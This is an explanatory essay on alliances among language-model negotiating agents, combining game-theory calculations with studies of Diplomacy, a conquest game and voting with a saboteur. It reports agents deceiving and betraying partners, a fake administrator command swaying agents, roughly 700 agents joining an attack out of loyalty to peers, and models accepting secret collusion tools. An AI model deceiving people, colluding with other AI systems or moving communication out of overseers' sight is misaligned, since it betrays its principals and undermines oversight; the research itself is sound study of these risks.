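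The models may have had a good reason to work together, since groups can answer questions better than single agents. Mixed groups of models were 0.81 accurate, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for groups with only one kind of model. So language models might choose partners for their complementary abilities, even when the stated payoffs are higher for working alone. In a negotiation over 100 points, B or C could then pick A because it runs on a better model, even though A's vote requires giving up more points. To test this, researchers would have to let the agents choose their partners and bargain over the shares in the same game.

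## Do alliances between AI agents hold, and do they change the result?

An alliance can change the result considerably if its members keep to it. Suppose A, B and C are negotiating, two votes are enough to pass a deal, and A and B agree to vote together. When A or B proposes, the offer gives A 45 points and B 55. When C proposes, A and B both vote no unless the offer gives A at least 30 and B at least 10.

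| Proposer | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| B | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Average with the pact | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Average without it | 33.3 | 36.7 | 30 |

The pact takes 10 points from C. It avoids the joint-bargaining paradox because each member keeps its own chance to propose.

Both members would also gain from any other split that gives A between 35 and 50 of the points when either of them proposes. Within that range they have to bargain with each other, and no third agent can replace either of them without ending the pact. The Nash solution would give A 42.5 points and its ally 57.5, so that both gain equally. Bargaining strength may therefore still decide how allies divide what they win.

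It also affects who makes a good ally. We can work out the same kind of pact for each pair:

| Members | Joint gain from the pact | Outsider's average without the pact | Outsider's average with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | C: 30 | C: 20 |
| A and C | 13.3 | B: 36.7 | B: 23.3 |
| B and C | 3.3 | A: 33.3 | A: 30 |

Both pacts that include A bring their members more than the pact that excludes it. Without a pact, A's fallback makes the others less willing to deal with it, because they must give A 30 points to get its vote. When A is in a bloc, the outsider has to give those points, so the same fallback makes A a more valuable ally.

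### The temptation to break the pact

These figures assume that the members keep their promises. When C proposes, it can offer B 20 points and A nothing, and keep 80. B would get only 10 by staying loyal, so it has a reason to accept. If B breaks the pact only when C proposes, the averages become 30 for A, 43.3 for B and 26.7 for C, which leaves A worse off than it would have been without any pact.

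The temptation is even greater for a member that proposes. C will vote for an offer of 0, so A could take all 100 points with C's vote instead of sharing them with B. A would gain 55 points this way, and B could gain 45 by doing the same. If the agents negotiate only once and nothing enforces the pact, we should therefore expect the same result as without it.

Repeated negotiations could make loyalty worthwhile. Suppose the three agents keep playing the same game, and the pact ends for good once somebody breaks it. Keeping the pact is worth 6.7 points to A and 3.3 to B in each later negotiation. A will stay loyal only if it values each negotiation at least 89 per cent as much as the one before, and B only if it values each at least 93 per cent as much. Only very patient agents could sustain the pact, because a single betrayal brings much more than the few points gained per negotiation by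 staying loyal.

### Diplomacy with and without messages

Most evidence on whether AI agents keep their promises to allies comes from games. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War and try to capture 18 of 34 supply centres. They exchange messages each turn and then give their orders simultaneously. Players usually need allies, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

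In 2022, Meta's Cicero reached human-level performance in Diplomacy by combining a language model with a strategic planner. Wongkamjan and colleagues later attributed its success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication (cited in Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Diplomacy*). DeepMind researchers also published a study of negotiation and honesty among Diplomacy agents in 2022. AI players of that period needed special training for the game.

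Duffy and colleagues instead tested general-purpose language models with no such training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. The players had three rounds of messages before each set of moves, and the games ended no later than 1925. Players scored points for surviving and holding supply centres, with a bonus for an early win.

More capable models generally scored higher, even though they had to manage alliances. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 points, compared with 31.1 for Mistral-Small. Across the models, scores correlated at 0.65 with LMArena ratings. This supports the view that bargaining strength decides the outcome, but only against weak opponents. If the six opponents had been more capable, they might have been better at uniting against a leader.

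Relations with the other powers usually worsened as a player's army grew, but o3 stayed on good terms with them. The researchers suspected that this held o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. They therefore reran the games without messages for o3 and Kimi-K2, the two highest-scoring models. o3 then outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, a statistically significant lead (p = 0.021). Its lead with messages had been 0.65 points, which was not significant (p = 0.79).

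These results suggest that talk may shrink a stronger player's lead, but 20 games per model are too few to show it. A lead can be statistically significant in one condition but not the other even when its true size is the same in both. The observed lead fell by 2.45 points, and the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7 for that fall, so the data are compatible with anything from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of about 8. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 2.45 points would take roughly 200 games per model in each condition.

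Even a clear fall would have more than one possible explanation. Messages might have made o3 more restrained, as the researchers suspected, or they might have helped Kimi-K2 find allies. The two models also never played in the same game, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a strong agent negotiates with a slightly weaker rival.

### Which promises do agents keep?

Duffy and colleagues also tracked promises made by four models, over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another checked whether France's next orders kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 per cent, with the other two models in between. The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise:

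| Model | Non-aggression pact | Staying neutral | Joining an attack | Supporting another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The models mostly kept promises to leave someone alone and broke promises of active help. The pact between A and B is closer to a promise of active help, because a member that proposes has to give up about half of the points.

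Some broken promises were mistakes rather than betrayals. The second copy of GPT-4o also counted failures to act, and the game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. The models had particular trouble with support orders. A model that promised support and then wrote an invalid order would look disloyal even though it had tried to help. More capable agents might therefore keep more promises of help without being any more loyal.

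Another experiment tested whether words alone could weaken an alliance. Turkey had one round of messages to improve relations with the six other powers, which were played by Mistral-Small and all considered it an enemy at the start. Apologies and lies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator changed a power's attitude 31 per cent of the time, and the change was larger than with the other methods.

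C could try something similar on B instead of offering it 20 points. However, the experiment measured only the attitudes that the other powers declared after the messages, and they could change those without giving anything up. It doesn't show whether they would have stopped attacking Turkey.

### Temporary allies in a conquest game

A poor negotiator can still win a game of Diplomacy by planning well. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a simpler game in which alliances should matter more. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret objective to control two regions of the map, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. They can negotiate in private and send troops to strengthen an opponent, but no deal is binding.

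In one game, Yellow allied with Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it and used the renewed alliance to get more troops. Yellow then attacked Blue and won.

To measure the effect of negotiation, the researchers barred one agent from negotiating while the others could still talk. The agent's win rate fell from 22.2 per cent to 12.3 per cent, although it ran on the same models and played from the same starting positions. This is good evidence that access to partners affects who wins, but it doesn't isolate the effect of alliances, because the agent also lost the chance to learn about parts of the map it couldn't see.

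Telling an agent to deal with only one opponent raised the share of agreements it kept from 70.6 to 77.0 per cent. Its win rate fell to 16.7 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Loyalty to one partner therefore brought no visible advantage in a game that only one player can win.

Capability still mattered when the agents could choose partners. In games played from a smaller set of 82 starting positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent for agents drawn from a pool of six models. The human players, 40 students and staff from the researchers' university, won 41.5 per cent.

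People kept 65.4 per cent of their agreements, significantly less than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.7 per cent but not significantly different from the 70.2 per cent kept by the mixed group of agents (p = 0.43). O'Neill and colleagues' description of people as significantly less reliable partners than the AI agents therefore holds only for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

However, Gemini 3.1 Pro's private reasoning showed that it sent deceptive messages in 31.2 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 20.2 per cent for the mixed group. An agent can mislead a partner about its aims and still do what it promised.

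The researchers then changed one agent's prompt to see whether it could win more often:

| Instruction | Win rate | Effect on its negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | – |
| Bargain more aggressively | 30.9% | Accepted 51.5% of deals without a counteroffer, down from 68.5% |
| Seek more support | 30.9% | Opponents promised it about twice as much support per deal |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | Deceived in 83.0% of negotiations, up from 21.1% |

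All three increases were statistically significant. The aggressive agent still reached a deal in about 95 per cent of its negotiations, so the others didn't avoid it as B and C avoid A under majority rule. But each deal was with a single opponent, and the agent wasn't competing with others to sell a vote. The result therefore doesn't show that toughness is safe when two agents can impose a deal on the third.

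The deceptive agent kept 62.2 per cent of its agreements, only about 8 percentage points less than before. It may have won more often partly because its promises remained fairly believable. The experiment changed only one agent at a time. If all four players had followed the same instruction, they couldn't all have won more often, and they might have stopped making deals.

### Knowing whom to trust is not enough

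Agents that meet repeatedly could learn which partners to avoid. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, with five parties that negotiated 20 projects in a row and needed four votes for a deal. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but the four honest parties could always find a deal that was better for all of them than the fallback.

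The saboteur needed only one more no vote to block such a deal. Some honest parties were hard bargainers, which held out for more than their fallbacks. A hard bargainer wanted an agreement, but if it voted against a good deal, its vote and the saboteur's were enough to block the deal.

After each negotiation, the agents gave each other trust scores, which they carried into the next one. The researchers compared three ways of calculating these scores. By the fifth negotiation, agents in the groups with two hard bargainers trusted the saboteur least in at least 82.5 per cent of their assessments. Knowing whom to distrust didn't by itself significantly increase the number of agreements. The researchers therefore also gave some groups guidance on how to use the scores when proposing and voting.

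When agents chose their own criteria for trust, the agreement rates were:

| Model | Hard bargainers | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Two | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | One | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Two | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |

The largest gain was 23 points, for Grok 4.1 Fast in groups with one hard bargainer. Guidance with random numbers in place of the trust scores produced no significant gain over having no scores.

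They also gave Grok the guidance along with trust scores it had formed without guidance. In groups with one hard bargainer, this raised the agreement rate by 16.5 to 30.5 points over the scores alone, depending on how the agents calculated trust. The improvement therefore came mainly from using the same information differently, rather than from better judgments about whom to trust.

Many of the failed negotiations came close to agreement. Among the failed Gemini negotiations that had two hard bargainers and trust scores, about 90 per cent included a deal that suited every honest party but that a hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected. For Grok, the figure was at most 48 per cent. The hard bargainer usually distrusted the saboteur already, but it noticed in only 0.8 per cent of cases that the saboteur's rejection had left the hard bargainer with the deciding vote.

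Trust scores and guidance helped agents plan coalitions. Without trust scores, at most 13 per cent of the proposals examined were designed to pass without the saboteur's vote. With scores and guidance, 41 to 52 per cent were. The proposers could identify a winning coalition but still needed its members to vote for the deal.

Some models didn't need trust scores to deal with the saboteur. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5 per cent of negotiations without them, and almost none of its deals were worse than the fallback of a party that accepted them. The main analysis leaves this model out because it had little room to improve. The reported gains therefore apply to models that often fail to reach agreement, and we shouldn't expect them from every language-model agent.

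A more effective coalition can create more agreements, but the study doesn't show which of its members benefits most. It measures whether the honest parties reach a deal and how much they gain on average, but doesn't compare their individual shares.

### Turning a group against one party

A saboteur can also try to form a coalition against another party. In 2023, Abdelnabi and colleagues told one GPT-4 agent in their six-party games to isolate another party by proposing deals that the target would oppose but the rest might support. When all six agents tried to compromise, 81 per cent of games ended in a successful deal. The rate fell to 63 per cent when the saboteur chose its target and 58 per cent when the researchers chose the target.

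These figures somewhat overstate the damage, because a deal in the games with a saboteur had to satisfy all five other parties, whereas the ordinary games allowed one dissatisfied party. Each rate also comes from only 20 games, so the difference between 63 and 58 per cent could easily be due to chance.

The saboteur's target, which the researchers chose, received a lower score in the final deal. The attack worked better when the saboteur wanted the same things as the proposer and the party with the budget, since no deal could pass without those two. When the saboteur pushed for deals that most parties opposed, the other agents often ignored it and supported the majority's proposals. The saboteur's influence seems to have depended on whether it could side with the agents that the rules made powerful.

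### Would copies of one model vote together?

Many principals may choose the same model, so some negotiations will include several copies of it or several models from one company. These agents could act as a bloc from the start. Copies might predict each other more easily, but this doesn't guarantee loyalty, because each would still have its own fallback and its own principal to serve. If A and B ran on the same model, A could predict that C's offer of 20 points would tempt B.

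No study found so far directly tests whether copies of one model favour each other in a negotiation by giving them several of the votes and comparing their behaviour with that of a mixed group. Duffy and colleagues used six copies of Devstral-Small in their Diplomacy games, but they didn't measure whether the copies favoured each other over France. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) studies self-recognition in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common pot, rather than in a negotiation where two agents can leave out a third.

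*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It finds that models show regard for one another mainly within their own model family. It also cites research in which models judging answers sometimes preferred those from the same model, and evidence that Claude models favour Anthropic. But its results don't establish how far such preferences make collusion possible.

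In an incident discussed in the same paper, roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers" and risked their own success for the group. Commentators disagree about whether this was altruism or a habit from training. The agents were not dividing a prize, so the incident doesn't show whether they would have refused a better offer from an outsider.

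*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tests a situation closer to C's offer to B. The researchers put agents from 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models into arbitrarily labelled groups and had them play ten rounds of a points-sharing game. A label alone had a large effect only when agents gave up nothing by favouring their group. The effect shrank sharply once they could keep points for themselves. They favoured their group mainly because they had seen its members favour each other, and a history of equal treatment reduced the favouritism to almost nothing.

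If running on the same model works like one of these labels, a few points should easily separate copies that have never met. Copies that have already helped each other may be harder to separate. The study found that a group with such a history "cannot be bought", though an invitation could get weaker models to leave. C's 20 points might therefore fail to win over B if A and B had kept their pact through several earlier negotiations. Running on the same model may also matter more to an agent than sharing an arbitrary label.

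Many models will at least accept tools that would let them collude. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) reports that ten of twelve models accepted secret tools, including a private channel, in at least 98 per cent of offers that described the tools as unfair.
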